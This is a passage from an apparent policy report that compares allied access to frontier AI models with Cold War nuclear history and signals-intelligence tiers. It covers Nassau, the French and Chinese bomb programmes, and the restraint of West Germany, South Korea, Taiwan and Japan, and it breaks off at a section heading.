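Macmillan met Kennedy at Nassau that December. According to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation* (1962) for 19 December, Kennedy offered to split the remaining cost of Skybolt, so that $100 million would get Britain a system worth about $500 million. He also offered Hound Dog, another bomber-launched missile. Macmillan wanted Polaris, a submarine-launched missile. Kennedy hesitated because a special favour to Britain would annoy France and prompt demands in West Germany. Lord Home, the British foreign secretary, answered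 that a rift between London and Washington would damage NATO far more than a row with the French. Macmillan blamed himself for the situation and said he should have continued with the British missile.

The next day Macmillan warned that failure to agree would force "an agonizing reappraisal" of British policy, and he got most of what he wanted. In the American Presidency Project's *Joint Statement Following Discussions With Prime Minister Macmillan*, the United States promised Polaris missiles without warheads, and Britain promised to build the submarines and the warheads. Britain would assign the force to NATO except when it decided that "supreme national interests" were at stake.

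Britain could now fire its weapons without American permission, but it could not replace the missiles without American help. When Polaris aged, Britain bought its successor, Trident, and it draws those missiles from a stock shared with the US Navy. Britain had reached step 3 on the hedging scale, an independent capability, by the 1950s. After Nassau it could still act independently in a crisis, but it depended on the United States for the next generation of equipment. A state that holds a model's weights but cannot train a new version is in roughly the same position. According to a later British government memorandum, reproduced by the Acronym Institute, Washington could not share nuclear technology with Britain at all without the 1958 agreement.

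Macmillan was candid at Nassau about why Britain wanted the force. The State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation* for the second day records that he called the whole thing ridiculous, since seven or eight British units added nothing to an arsenal that could already blow up the world. He said it was partly "keeping up with the Joneses" and that a country with a great past had to keep its dignity. But in the same speech he mentioned Soviet rocket threats during the Suez crisis and a later threat to Kuwait, when Britain might have had to face an enemy alone. He was bargaining, and both arguments served him, but neither concerned an American refusal to share designs.

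### France and the lesson of Suez

Unlike Britain, France was never a partner in the wartime nuclear project. French physicists had led the field before the war, and several worked on the project in Britain and Canada, but the Quebec Agreement forbade Britain to share information with France without American consent. The McMahon Act then ruled out help from the United States. France's remaining option was to use its own scientists and uranium.

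General de Gaulle set up a French atomic energy agency in October 1945. In 1952 the government approved reactors that could produce enough plutonium for bombs, and at the end of 1954 Prime Minister Pierre Mendès France secretly started weapons work. That year had given France two reasons to worry. The United States had declined to send bombers to save the French garrison at Dien Bien Phu in Vietnam, and France's allies had agreed to rearm West Germany. Strategic Simplicity's *Les Défis de la Dimension Européenne* adds a third motive, the memory of the German occupation. The first leaders of the agency's military arm often came from the Resistance and meant to prevent another occupation.

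The Suez crisis came two years later. In the autumn of 1956 Britain, France and Israel attacked Egypt, which had nationalised the Suez Canal. The Soviet premier hinted at rocket attacks on London and Paris. The United States opposed the invasion and put financial pressure on Britain until it stopped. France could not go on alone, so it stopped too. Guy Mollet, the French prime minister, had been unenthusiastic about a national bomb but now backed one. On 30 November, within weeks of the ceasefire, the French defence ministry and atomic agency signed a protocol for the work that led to a test.

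Suez clearly sped up France's programme, which had already begun. Britain suffered the same humiliation in the same week but drew the opposite conclusion, so the same shock can affect allies differently. When Macmillan took office two months later, he set about repairing relations with Washington. Britain already had a bomb to bargain with, while France had only reactors.

In April 1958 one of the last governments of the Fourth Republic, which had governed France since 1946, ordered a nuclear test for early 1960. De Gaulle returned to power in June and kept the date, and France exploded its first bomb in the Algerian desert on 13 February 1960. By then Washington was willing to put American-owned weapons on French soil, but de Gaulle refused them without French control because he wanted France to have its own weapons rather than a larger share of an ally's protection.

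According to DefenceTalk, a defence news site, three American presidents refused to help de Gaulle's nuclear programme because they distrusted his foreign policy and feared that the two Germanys would want weapons next. Kennedy cited the concern about Germany at Nassau and said that helping France would not change de Gaulle at all, so even the United States did not believe its refusals were driving the programme.

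Kennedy did make France one offer, of Polaris missiles on the terms Macmillan had accepted, according to Time's *Foreign Relations Beyond Skybolt*. De Gaulle turned it down in January 1963, pointing out that France had neither the submarines to launch the missiles nor the hydrogen warheads to fit them. The same terms were worth far less to France because it was a generation behind Britain.

In the mid-1960s the United States also blocked the export of large American computers that the French atomic agency wanted for its calculations. Partly in response, France launched the Plan Calcul in 1966 to create a domestic computer industry. In March of that year de Gaulle took France out of NATO's integrated military command and told foreign forces to leave the country. France stayed in the alliance but did not join the nuclear consultation group that NATO set up that December. French bombers had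 carried nuclear weapons since 1964, so de Gaulle already had an alternative to American command when he reduced his reliance on it.

American policy reversed under Richard Nixon, who concluded that he could not stop the French programme and might as well use it. Richard Ullman, a political scientist at Princeton, revealed the secret American help in his 1989 article "The Covert French Connection". According to History News Network, officials called the method he found "negative guidance". French scientists explained what they meant to try, and the Americans let them know when they were on the wrong track, without handing over a design. Ullman had dated the start of the help to 1973, but documents made public in 2011 moved it back to 1970 and 1971. Tertrais (2011), in *New Revelations in US-French Nuclear Cooperation*, also put the turning point at 1970.

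Whether this broke the law is still arguable. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Shared A-Secrets With France* reported the official reply to Ullman that the cooperation was confidential but not covert and had always complied with the Atomic Energy Act. Even so, France's arrangement was much poorer than Britain's. France secretly received hints about ten years after its first test, while Britain received designs under a published treaty less than six years after its own.

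Historians who doubt that American behaviour produced the French bomb have two main arguments. Lawrence Scheinman, who studied the Fourth Republic's atomic policy in the 1960s, traced the programme to a small group of officials, officers and politicians who kept it going through a succession of weak governments. He cited the series of technical decisions that committed France to plutonium before any cabinet had openly chosen to build a bomb. The second argument is Jacques Hymans's account of proud and fearful leaders, which Debs and Monteiro dispute. It uses Mendès France as a main case and treats German rearmament as central. Both accounts fit the dates better than one that begins at Suez, but neither explains why Mollet changed his mind in 1956. Doubt about American protection does explain it. France probably would have built a bomb anyway, later and with less money. American help with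 designs would not have stopped it, but American support in 1954 and 1956 might at least have slowed it.

### China and the sample bomb

The Soviet Union, the leading state in the Chinese case, went furthest both in giving help and in withdrawing it. It gave China more help than the United States gave France before any test, then withdrew all of it. *Between Aid and Restriction* (Shen and Xia, 2012) reconstructs this history from Chinese and Russian archives and interviews with participants.

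In early 1950 Stalin showed Mao Zedong a film of the first Soviet atomic test and let him know that Soviet weapons could protect China. Mao concluded that he needed his own. In October 1954 he asked Stalin's successor, Nikita Khrushchev, for help. Khrushchev, taken by surprise, said that Soviet protection made a Chinese programme unnecessary, and offered a small research reactor instead. On 15 January 1955, during a crisis over Taiwan in which the United States had threatened nuclear attack, the Chinese leadership approved a weapons programme. Mao told the meeting that China could succeed with or without Soviet help.

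That meeting took place more than four years before the Soviet refusal, so the refusal cannot have caused the decision. In the meantime, the Soviet Union supplied China with a 7,000-kilowatt reactor, a cyclotron (a machine for accelerating particles), uranium prospectors and training near Moscow, all nominally for peaceful use. The Chinese physics institute had about 60 nuclear physicists when the chief Soviet adviser arrived in 1957 and 6,000 when he left in late 1959.

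Soviet help with the weapons themselves depended on Khrushchev's political needs. In June 1957 rivals in the party leadership tried to remove him. He survived, sent an envoy to ask for Mao's backing, and got it. On 15 October the Soviet Union signed an accord with China, agreeing to supply a sample atomic bomb with drawings, equipment for enriching uranium, and missiles. Shen and Xia interpret the accord as repayment for Mao's support.

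Even at its most generous, Soviet nuclear and missile aid to China was tiered. Soviet specialists could lecture only on the 1951 bomb design, each on his own part of it. Moscow turned down a proposal to share a more advanced design and kept back its work on nuclear submarines. The R-2 missile that Chinese troops trained on had already left Soviet service. Marshal Nie Rongzhen, who ran the Chinese programme, believed that the Soviets meant to stay well ahead by passing on third-line or outdated equipment, which would have kept China in a lower tier permanently. In 1956, when Moscow would offer only training for students, he had told his staff that missile work would go ahead with or without Soviet aid.

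The break began in the summer of 1958, when China shelled an island held by Taiwan without consulting Moscow. China then obtained an unexploded American Sidewinder missile. The Soviets asked for it, but the Chinese stalled for months and then handed it over with a vital part of its guidance system missing. Khrushchev also feared that China would pull him into a war with the United States, a risk Snyder calls entrapment. He decided that when it came to China mastering atomic technology, "the later the better".

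By then the sample bomb was in sealed railway cars. Soviet officials first asked the Chinese to build a special storeroom for it, then found fault with the storeroom, then approved it and still sent nothing. On 20 June 1959 Moscow wrote that it was suspending delivery so as not to spoil the Geneva talks on a nuclear test ban, and that the two sides could reconsider the matter in two years. American officials had made a similar argument to Attlee in 1946, citing the talks at the United Nations. In both cases the ally's access depended on the leading state's negotiations with others.

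Moscow meant the letter as a warning and went on supplying other military technology. But after more quarrels, it had called home all its specialists in the Chinese nuclear industry by August 1960. Of the 30 nuclear projects that the Soviet Union had promised to help build, nine were complete that September, and another nine had to shut down for lack of equipment. The Chinese named their bomb project 596, after the year and month of the refusal. They had set themselves five years to master the technology and met that target, testing a bomb on 16 October 1964.

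Historians disagree about how much the Soviets helped. Shen and Xia argue that China could not have tested in 1964 without the Soviet agreements, and that the withdrawal may have slowed the work considerably while hardening Mao's resolve. The Defence Horizon Journal's *Why Was The Chinese Nuclear Program So Efficient?* disputes Moscow's claim to have saved China at least 15 years and contends that the aid became a hindrance in the long term. This view has some merit, since the Soviets withheld the barrier technology central to the enrichment plant, and the first Chinese bomb used enriched uranium. But it seems a stretch to call the aid a hindrance overall when it had supplied reactors, factories and thousands of trained people. A secretary at the Soviet embassy in Beijing thought that refusing to supply the sample bomb was a blunder, because the refusal came too late to stop the Chinese and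 deprived Moscow of its leverage.

Moscow never resumed its nuclear help to China, and by 1969 the two countries were fighting on their border. According to China Books Review's *The Bomb Is Back* (2026), Mao worried about a Soviet nuclear strike, and his party told the country to prepare for nuclear war with both superpowers.

### Counting the years

| | Britain | France | China |
|---|---|---|---|
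| What the leading state withheld | Weapon designs and plant engineering, from 1946 | The same, and support at Dien Bien Phu and Suez | The sample bomb in 1959, then all experts in 1960 |
| The ally's other route | Its own veterans of the wartime project | Its own physicists and plutonium reactors | Factories and staff that Soviet aid had created |
| Furthest step on the hedging scale | 3, later with American missiles | 3 | 3, and it left the alliance in practice |
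| Time to first test | 6 years 2 months from the refusal, 5 years 9 months from the decision | 5 years 2 months from the decision | 5 years 4 months from the refusal, 9 years 9 months from the decision |
| Readmission | 1958, by treaty | About 1970, partial and secret | None |

The five or six years these countries took are a guide only for a determined ally that is already well along. Britain had scientists who had worked on the American bomb, France had approved its plutonium reactors two years before the 1954 decision, and China had received four years of Soviet training when the refusal came. All three were at or near step 2, the means to build quickly, at the start of that period. An ally starting from nothing would take much longer, and China's nearly ten years from decision to test, with Soviet help for about half of them, may be the better guide.

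By the test this report applies to AI, the refusal of help did not drive Britain, France or China to build nuclear weapons. With full help, each would very probably have built them anyway, and sooner. Doubts about allied protection did more to drive the decision, certainly in France and probably in Britain. China is harder to judge on this point, because Mao wanted his own bomb even while the Soviet promise of protection looked credible.

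Britain and France both got help after they had shown that they could build nuclear weapons without it, a condition that Congress had written into law. At Nassau, Kennedy explained that he would not help de Gaulle because any other country that became an atomic power would then expect the same help, and he had West Germany in mind.

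## Why West Germany, South Korea, Taiwan and Japan did not build nuclear weapons

Kennedy had good reason to worry about West Germany, which had joined France and Italy in a nuclear weapons project in 1957. Over the next fifteen years, South Korea and Taiwan started programmes of their own, and Japan secretly studied whether to build nuclear weapons. West Germany and the three Asian allies never built a bomb. Washington held each of them back with a different mix of threats, military protection and a voice in nuclear planning.

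A bomb needs either highly enriched uranium or plutonium, which engineers obtain by reprocessing spent reactor fuel. Enrichment and reprocessing also have uses in electricity generation, so an ally can acquire them for its power industry and come close to a bomb without deciding to build one. Political scientists call this nuclear latency, and it is step 2 on the hedging scale.

### A German attempt

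In 1954 West Germany promised not to make nuclear weapons on its own territory, as part of the settlement that restored its sovereignty. In July 1956 the New York Times reported that the chairman of the American Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted to cut the US Army by a third. The report alarmed the West German chancellor, Konrad Adenauer, who wrote to the American secretary of state that Europe was losing confidence in the United States. That October he moved his minister for atomic affairs, Franz Josef Strauss, to the defence ministry, and by the end of 1957 West Germany was working with France and Italy on nuclear weapons. The project was in France, so it did not break the letter of the 1954 promise, which covered only German soil. De Gaulle ended the project in June 1958, soon after he returned to power, and West Germany never started another.

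In *Atomic Assurance*, Lanoszka (2018) argues from cases like this one that allies judge a protector more by the troops it stations nearby than by its declarations or even its nuclear weapons. Troops can fight, and an enemy that attacks them brings their country into the war. An ally that expects them to leave starts looking for a substitute. The timing of the German project fits this argument, because relations between Bonn and Moscow were improving in the years before 1958, so a growing Soviet threat does not explain it. Status also mattered, since Adenauer did not want West Germany to rank below Britain and France inside NATO. Lanoszka thinks West Germany might have accepted a lower rank if it had trusted the American guarantee. If so, the stability of a tier depends less on the size of the gap between it and the tier above than on how much the ally trusts the state above it.

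### Sharing the weapons but not the decision

From the late 1950s the United States kept nuclear warheads in West Germany for German aircraft and missile units to deliver. Under this system, known as nuclear sharing, American soldiers guarded the warheads and only the American president could release them. A German unit therefore needed the consent of both governments to fire, but the United States could fire its own weapons from German soil. NATO still uses this system, and American bombs remain in Germany for German pilots to carry.

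Dual control only partly reassured the West German government, because West Germany would have been the battlefield. In a nuclear war that NATO simulated in 1955, West Germany suffered more than five million casualties. Ten years later Robert McNamara, the American defence secretary, admitted to his West German counterpart that there was no rational plan for using the nuclear weapons kept in Europe.

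The Kennedy administration proposed the Multilateral Force, a fleet of ships that NATO members would own together. Crews of mixed nationality would operate its Polaris missiles, and the United States would keep a veto over firing them. Kennedy suspected that the Germans would cool on the idea once they saw how little they would get for their money. Britain wanted to keep its own force, France was hostile, and several smaller allies lost interest. Moscow came to reject any nonproliferation treaty that allowed such a fleet. West Germany was the only firm supporter, because it saw the fleet as a way to tie American nuclear power to Europe. By early 1965 the Johnson administration had quietly given up on the proposal.

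### What the Nuclear Planning Group let West Germany decide

McNamara then offered consultation in place of shared hardware. NATO set up the Nuclear Planning Group in December 1966 and gave West Germany a permanent seat, along with the United States, Britain and Italy, while smaller members took turns. The German defence minister could now get information about American weapons in Europe, question the plans for them, and help write NATO's guidelines on when to use them. Britain and West Germany drafted the first guidelines for using battlefield nuclear weapons, and NATO adopted them in 1969.

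The group could neither order nor forbid the use of a nuclear weapon. The American president still decided whether to use American weapons, and had promised in 1962 to consult allies first if time and circumstances allowed. West Germany could refuse to let its own crews take part in a nuclear strike, but it had no legal veto over an American strike, even one on German territory. It had gained influence over the rules NATO wrote in peacetime, but no binding say in a war. Lanoszka counts this as a defeat for Bonn, which had wanted a share in the weapons themselves. West Germany's influence over the rules still mattered, because a president in a crisis chooses among options that planners have already prepared.

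### Whether threats stopped West Germany

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which opened for signature in 1968, forbids members without nuclear weapons from acquiring them. For West Germany, signing meant legally accepting a place in the lower tier. Opponents in Bonn called it "a Versailles of cosmic dimension", referring to the 1919 peace treaty that Germans had resented.

*Alliance Coercion and Nuclear Restraint* (Gerzhoy, 2015) argues that security guarantees alone did not persuade West Germany to forgo nuclear weapons, and that Washington may also have had to threaten military abandonment. Alliance coercion means using an ally's dependence to change its behaviour. Gerzhoy relies on a February 1968 conversation between Walt Rostow, President Johnson's national security adviser, and Rainer Barzel, a leading Christian Democrat. Rostow said that if Germany chose to defend itself with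 its own nuclear weapons, it would "tear apart the Alliance" and might well be destroyed in the period that followed.

Lanoszka replies that Bonn had already decided against a national bomb, and that Barzel left the threat out of his memorandum to Chancellor Kurt Kiesinger. Kiesinger never signed the treaty, but Willy Brandt signed it in November 1969, weeks after replacing him. Brandt wanted better relations with the Soviet bloc, which had made a German signature one of its tests of good faith. By then the superpowers had also agreed to limit the treaty to 25 years and to let European inspectors enforce the controls on German plants. The German parliament ratified it in 1975.

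Lanoszka's reading of that one conversation is more convincing. However, Brandt had warned that Germany would stand alone outside the treaty, and his adviser Egon Bahr worried about straining relations with "our protector". Both men could see what might follow from a refusal without being threatened. Dependence on the United States probably explains part of what Gerzhoy attributes to coercion.

When an ally's main fear is abandonment, a threat to end the alliance works best with a promise of continued protection if the ally stops its nuclear programme, as the Ford administration's handling of South Korea in 1975 shows. In the decision rule, reassurance lowers p, the chance of losing the protector's support, while a threat raises C, the cost of a programme, by adding the loss of the alliance to it. The threat also raises p unless the ally believes that stopping will secure its protection.

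### South Korea's French plant

In July 1969 President Nixon announced that Asian allies would have to do more for their own defence, a policy called the Nixon Doctrine. The next month he told South Korea's president, Park Chung-hee, that the United States would not reduce its commitments. Within months Nixon had decided to cut the American force in South Korea by about half. One of its two infantry divisions left in 1971, reducing American troops there from 61,000 to about 40,000. Park had sent roughly 50,000 soldiers to fight alongside the Americans in Vietnam, and his government had assumed that this would keep the American troops in Korea.

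In August 1970 Park's government set up two agencies to look into developing weapons, and in 1972 it began a secret nuclear programme called Project 890. The United States had cut its troops in South Korea by a third but kept the same number of battlefield nuclear weapons there. This is some of Lanoszka's best evidence that troops reassure allies more than warheads do. But Park had other reasons to doubt American protection. North Korean commandos had tried to kill him in 1968, and Washington had refused to promise automatic retaliation for another such raid.

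South Korea needed foreign help to make plutonium. By 1974 it had a contract with a French company for the design of a reprocessing plant, and it was also seeking a reactor from Canada. By early 1975 American officials had concluded that the purpose was a bomb. They threatened to block export loans for South Korea's second nuclear power station and pressed the French and Canadian governments to pull out. Richard Sneider, the American ambassador, told his British colleague that his orders were to warn President Park that Washington would end all economic aid and remove its nuclear weapons from the country. Lanoszka found no document that threatened an end to the alliance itself, and President Ford had promised Park that the remaining American troops would stay. South Korea ratified the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1975 and gave up the French plant in 1976.

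South Korea was easy for the United States to pressure. Imports had risen from under a tenth of its energy supply to more than half, it relied on American reactors and fuel, and its weapons work had barely begun. American pressure stopped a purchase but did not end the interest behind it. The settlement was soon disturbed when Jimmy Carter won the presidency in November 1976 after promising to take American forces out of South Korea. That same month, Park told an adviser to develop a full nuclear industry "without making much noise". Carter later dropped the withdrawal, but South Korean scientists still carried out plutonium experiments in the early 1980s that broke the country's inspection agreements.

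### Taiwan, stopped twice

Taiwan began its nuclear weapons programme in 1967, three years after China's first nuclear test. It bought a Canadian reactor that could yield at least ten kilograms of weapons-grade plutonium a year. It also tried to buy a reprocessing plant from a West German firm, but the West German government blocked the sale at American urging. For years afterwards, American diplomats pressed Taiwan for promises and repeatedly found reasons to doubt them. When Taiwan's foreign minister was about to repeat his assurances, Henry Kissinger, the secretary of state, instructed the ambassador not to sound satisfied. Under President Carter, the United States learned that the reactor had ports outside the reach of inspectors. It demanded that Taiwan stop all work on bomb-usable material and hand over its plutonium, and Taiwan agreed. In 1978 the Americans discovered a secret enrichment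 programme and shut that down too. Taiwan's president complained that the United States treated his country "in a fashion which few other countries would tolerate".

Washington moved its diplomatic recognition to Beijing in 1979 and ended its defence treaty with Taiwan. Taiwanese scientists later experimented with separating plutonium and began building a new laboratory for it. In January 1988 Chang Hsien-yi, the deputy director of Taiwan's nuclear research institute and an informant for the CIA, defected to the United States and revealed the work. Washington then forced Taiwan to close the laboratory and the reactor.

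The political scientist Nicholas Miller argues that Taiwan stopped because of American sanctions. A law passed in 1976 cut off aid to countries that traded in enrichment technology without accepting inspections, and he says Taiwan stopped once it understood the penalties. Lanoszka credits American spies, pointing out that the United States found the secret enrichment programme within a year of the law taking effect and the plutonium laboratory a decade later. The two explanations are compatible, because a penalty deters little if the ally expects nobody to notice. Neither explanation suggests that Taiwan stopped because it trusted the United States. It still depended on American arms after it lost the treaty, and it stopped because the United States kept discovering its work.

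### Japan keeps the means

Japan never started a weapons programme. Its constitution renounced war, and public opposition to nuclear weapons was strong, especially after fallout from an American test reached the crew of a Japanese fishing boat in 1954. China's nuclear test in 1964 still unsettled the government. In January 1965 Prime Minister Eisaku Sato told President Johnson that if the Chinese had nuclear weapons, the Japanese should have them too.

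Later in the decade, as the United States looked for a way out of Vietnam, Sato's government commissioned a confidential study from four university scholars. Their first volume, in 1968, recommended that Japan keep the economic and technical potential to make nuclear weapons. The second, in 1970, advised against making them, because Japan had too little territory to absorb an attack and a bomb would provoke its communist neighbours and Washington. The study circulated so narrowly that its influence is unclear, but Japan's policy matched its recommendations. In 1969 Japan made centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, a national priority. It signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1970 but did not ratify it until 1976, with little American pressure.

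Washington later gave Japan long-term consent to reprocess spent fuel, which it has refused South Korea. Japan owns more than 40 tonnes of separated plutonium, most of it stored in Britain and France. International inspectors treat eight kilograms as enough for one bomb, so Japan's stock would in theory make about 5,000, although it comes from power reactors and is harder to use in weapons. South Koreans were comparing their treatment with Japan's as early as 1977, when a scientist suggested to the American ambassador that South Korea should get the same nuclear protection as Japan, unaware that it already had it.

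Narang (2017), *Strategies of Nuclear Proliferation*, treats hedging as a distinct strategy, alongside sprinting to a bomb, hiding the work, and building one under a patron's protection. The political scientist Vipin Narang also divides hedgers by motive. MIT's *A look at how countries go nuclear* describes Japan and Germany as "insurance hedgers", which rely on the United States but fear that it will abandon them. Argentina and Brazil are "technical hedgers", with pieces of the technology and no weapon. "Hard hedgers" such as Sweden and Switzerland were less close to Washington and considered a bomb before deciding against it. Reliable protection can keep an insurance hedger at step 2 indefinitely, but it gives a technical hedger no reason to change course. A government's motive for building an AI computing centre is similarly hard to judge, since the building looks the same whether it is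 meant for industry or insurance.

### The Washington Declaration and the Korean debate

In January 2023 South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, said publicly that his country might build its own nuclear weapons if the North Korean threat grew. Three months later he and President Biden issued the *Washington Declaration* (White House, 2023). In it, as VOV World reported, the United States promised to "make every effort to consult" South Korea on any possible use of nuclear weapons on the peninsula, and South Korea reaffirmed its commitment to the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The two governments also created the Nuclear Consultative Group, which gives South Korea more insight into American nuclear planning.

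The group resembles NATO's Nuclear Planning Group, but the United States removed its nuclear weapons from South Korea in 1991, and no South Korean aircraft is assigned to deliver them. A senior American official rejected even the phrase "de facto nuclear sharing", according to The Korea Times' *Washington Declaration will help deter NK threat but not 'nuclear sharing' agreement* (2023). Specialists quoted in Lee's *Experts* (2023) doubted that the declaration would calm South Korean worries.

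Its record since then is mixed. Aju Daily reported in 2023 that the group would meet four times a year, which would have meant about 14 meetings by now, but only the seventh takes place in Washington on 7 and 8 December 2026, according to The Korea Herald's *S. Korea, US to hold strategic talks on N.K. nuclear deterrence* (2026). The group has nonetheless survived a change of president in both countries. At its June meeting, officials reviewed information sharing, crisis procedures and joint drills, according to AsiaOne's *US, South Korea hold nuclear deterrence talks* (2026). The joint statement from that meeting again called for North Korea's disarmament, a goal the previous year's statement had left out, and a protector can change such wording far more easily than it can move troops.

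South Korea is also asking for more technology. Formal negotiations opened in June 2026 to carry out agreements that President Lee Jae Myung and President Trump reached in October 2025, including one on nuclear-powered submarines (Park 2026, *S. Korea, US align on nuclear submarines*). Seoul also wants to revise the agreement that limits its enrichment and reprocessing. In November its arms procurement agency approved a plan to start the submarine project in 2027 and deploy the first boat in the late 2030s. The country had still not secured American fuel for the reactors (Bahk 2026, *Korea's nuclear submarine project faces hurdles despite key approval*). Eliot Kang, a former American non-proliferation official, warned that South Korean talk of nuclear weapons could complicate the negotiations (Lee 2026, *Long road ahead for Korea-US nuclear sub cooperation, says ex-US official*). Yoon's remark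 may have helped to win the consultative group in 2023, but the same kind of talk could now prevent Seoul from getting the fuel.

### A French umbrella for Germany

Doubts about Washington have also revived the question of a European deterrent. Donald Trump's first election had already done so, as Kühn and Volpe (2017) noted in *Keine Atombombe, Bitte*, which argued against a German bomb. In early 2025 Friedrich Merz, soon to become German chancellor, called for talks with Paris and London about nuclear protection, and President Macron offered to debate extending French deterrence to European allies. In March 2026 Macron proposed that allies take part in French nuclear exercises and temporarily host French nuclear-capable aircraft. The French president alone would still decide whether to use the weapons.

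The German and French governments are now discussing a French nuclear guarantee, which is a change. The historians Badalassi and Gloriant describe a taboo on nuclear questions between Bonn and Paris that developed in the 1960s, while France was leaving NATO's command and West Germany was drawing closer to Washington. But a French guarantee would leave Germany on the same tier, with a second protector whose arsenal is much smaller than the American one. It would help if the United States withdrew, but it would repeat the arrangement that frustrated West Germany in 1966, in which its allies would consult it in peacetime but another country would make the decision in war.

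### The price of restraint

| | West Germany | South Korea | Taiwan | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the leading state withheld | Control of warheads and of the decision to use them | Reprocessing, and a division of troops from 1971 | Reprocessing and enrichment, then the defence treaty | Warheads, but little civilian technology |
| The ally's other route | France and Italy, then its own nuclear industry | French and Canadian suppliers | A Canadian reactor and its own laboratories | Its own centrifuges and reprocessing |
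| Furthest step on the hedging scale | 2 | Short of 2, though it aimed for 3 | Close to 2, though it aimed for 3 | 2 |
| Years from first move to settlement | 18 (1957 to 1975) | 6 (1970 to 1976), with later violations | 21 (1967 to 1988) | 12 (1964 to 1976) |
| Readmission | Planning group seat, 1966 | Consultative group, 2023 | None | Long-term consent to reprocess, 1988 |

Unlike Britain, West Germany, South Korea, Taiwan and Japan did not get nuclear weapons through readmission. They gained information, consultation or civilian technology, and stayed below the nuclear-armed tier.

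The United States paid heavily for this outcome. It kept six divisions in West Germany, which cost its balance of payments about $675 million a year by 1963, and its gold reserves shrank by almost a third between 1958 and 1962. It wanted West Germany to offset the cost of the troops by buying American weapons. West Germany signed agreements to do so but paid late, even after McNamara linked the payments to the troops. Similar bargaining continues in South Korea. *Seoul’s deal with Trump now hinges on two powers in Washington* (Ji, 2026) reports that delays to promised South Korean investment in the United States are holding back nuclear cooperation.

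The arrangement had drawbacks for the allies too, since they depended for decades on American protection, reactors and fuel. They also kept options that the United States would have preferred them not to have. According to one 1970 estimate, West Germany would within several years have power stations able to produce plutonium for 200 bombs a year. Germany closed its last power reactor in 2023, but Japan has kept its options for half a century. None of the four reached step 3, so by this report's test the nuclear tier did not drive them to build weapons. However, two settled at step 2, and the other two stopped short of it only after the United States had intervened repeatedly.

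An ally that accepted the lower tier in nuclear weapons got much of the benefit of a bomb without owning one. Hosted access to a frontier model offers a similar bargain, but the leading state can back out of it much faster. Nixon's order to remove one division from South Korea took about fifteen months to carry out, which gave Park time to object and negotiate. The American order to Anthropic in June 2026 gave allies no such time.

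## Tiers in intelligence sharing

The longest-lasting hierarchy of access among American allies is in signals intelligence (intercepting other countries' communications and breaking their codes), which dates from 1946 and still operates. The United States can cut off this intelligence overnight, just as it could cut off access to a hosted AI model. It has done so, or ordered it, at least four times: to Australia in the late 1940s, Britain in 1973, New Zealand in 1985 and Ukraine in 2025.

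### What the inner members exchange

Britain and the United States signed the UKUSA agreement in March 1946 to carry on their wartime codebreaking partnership. Its existence became common knowledge long before GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, officially acknowledged it in 2006, but the details stayed secret until 2010. AP's *Details of Cold War intelligence pact published* then quoted its central pledge, that each side would hand over its communications intelligence "without request and as a matter of routine". Negotiators had settled most of the terms by the previous November, in the draft published as NSA's *British-U.S. Communication Intelligence Agreement* (1945). The same terms reappear almost unchanged in a 1956 redraft, part of NSA's *UKUSA Agreement* (1955). (The NSA, or National Security Agency, is GCHQ's American counterpart.)

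The two countries exchange six kinds of product: intercepted messages, captured or purchased codebooks and equipment, analysis of who is transmitting to whom, the results of codebreaking, translated texts, and information about how foreign communications are organised. They also exchange methods. A party needs the other's agreement to withhold a product, but it can withhold a method simply by notifying the other and describing the method well enough to convey its significance. Even the closest ally therefore has a firmer claim to results than to techniques, which for AI would mean a firmer claim to a model's answers than to its weights.

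Either party may end the whole agreement at any time by giving notice, so no binding commitment has held it together for eighty years.

### Second and third parties

Canada, Australia and New Zealand did not sign the agreement, but it did not class them as outsiders, or "third parties". The United States could deal with Australia and New Zealand only through Britain or with British approval. It could deal directly with Canada after hearing Britain's views, and Canada lobbied for its own agreement with Washington, which it got in 1949, according to Station HYPO's *Six Decades of Second Party Relations* (2025), a reprint of an NSA history. The NSA now dates the extension of the pact to 1948 for Canada and 1956 for the other two. Filer (2019), in *Signals Intelligence in New Zealand during the Cold War*, found that all three already counted as collaborators by July 1948.

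Even within the inner tier, these countries joined on less favourable terms and received only the technical material that the head of the NSA or GCHQ judged relevant to their tasks. The NSA and the centre in Melbourne that served Australia and New Zealand were supposed to exchange everything on shared tasks, but in special circumstances either could withhold material at its own discretion, with no duty to tell the other.

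The four English-speaking partners are now known as second parties, and with the United States they make up the Five Eyes. Roughly thirty other countries, including Germany, France and Japan, are third parties, each with a separate and narrower arrangement with the NSA. A wider group, Nine Eyes, adds Denmark, France, the Netherlands and Norway to the Five Eyes. Electrospaces (2020), a researcher's blog on signals intelligence, identifies it as a coalition formed for the war in Afghanistan. Fourteen Eyes adds Germany, Belgium, Italy, Spain and Sweden to those nine.

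American officials also restrict access to individual documents. The marking NOFORN, short for "not releasable to foreign nationals", bars all foreigners, including the British, from seeing a document, while other markings list the countries that may see it. The June 2026 order on Anthropic's models covered all foreign nationals, as NOFORN does, and listed no exceptions.

Countries rarely move up a tier. New Zealand got direct relations with the NSA in 1980, three years after it set up a national agency, but it had been in the group since the 1940s. No third party is publicly known to have become a second party, so for Germany and France third-party status is a permanent tier.

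### Why the inner tier has lasted

Members give the United States things it cannot easily get alone, such as access to useful locations. Britain offers bases at home and in Cyprus. During the Falklands war of 1982, New Zealand's station at Waiouru picked up Argentine naval traffic that helped Britain locate the enemy fleet.

A country's contribution does not fully explain its place, though. A 1954 technical report described the Waiouru station as of only marginal value to the five countries' effort, with equipment too old to reach the main targets. New Zealand kept its place partly by lending people. Filer records that under a 1955 reorganisation, nearly a third of New Zealand's signals staff were to serve at Australian and British posts at any given time. The British and Americans give each other's liaison officers normally unrestricted access to the parts of their agencies that produce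 intelligence, apart from areas holding material they do not exchange. After decades of working this way, staff have friendships and habits across the agencies that a politician must overcome to restrict sharing.

The members also avoided dividing the work so sharply that one of them became helpless. In a mid-1950s appendix to the UKUSA agreement, the parties rejected, as a main principle, giving one side sole responsibility for a major codebreaking task. Their agencies were to exchange proposals for cutting duplication instead. Britain therefore kept its own codebreaking skill, which served as insurance and made it a more valuable partner.

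A common language and common enemies must have helped the Five Eyes, but with only five members it is hard to say how much. Members could still lose access to intelligence. Washington stopped sharing it with Australia after Soviet spy scandals there in 1947 and 1948. Australia set up a security service in 1949, and sharing resumed in 1952. The dispute was about leaks, which Australia could fix without building a rival system.

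An ally that only rents an AI model contributes little of this kind beyond its subscription fees.

### Britain in 1973

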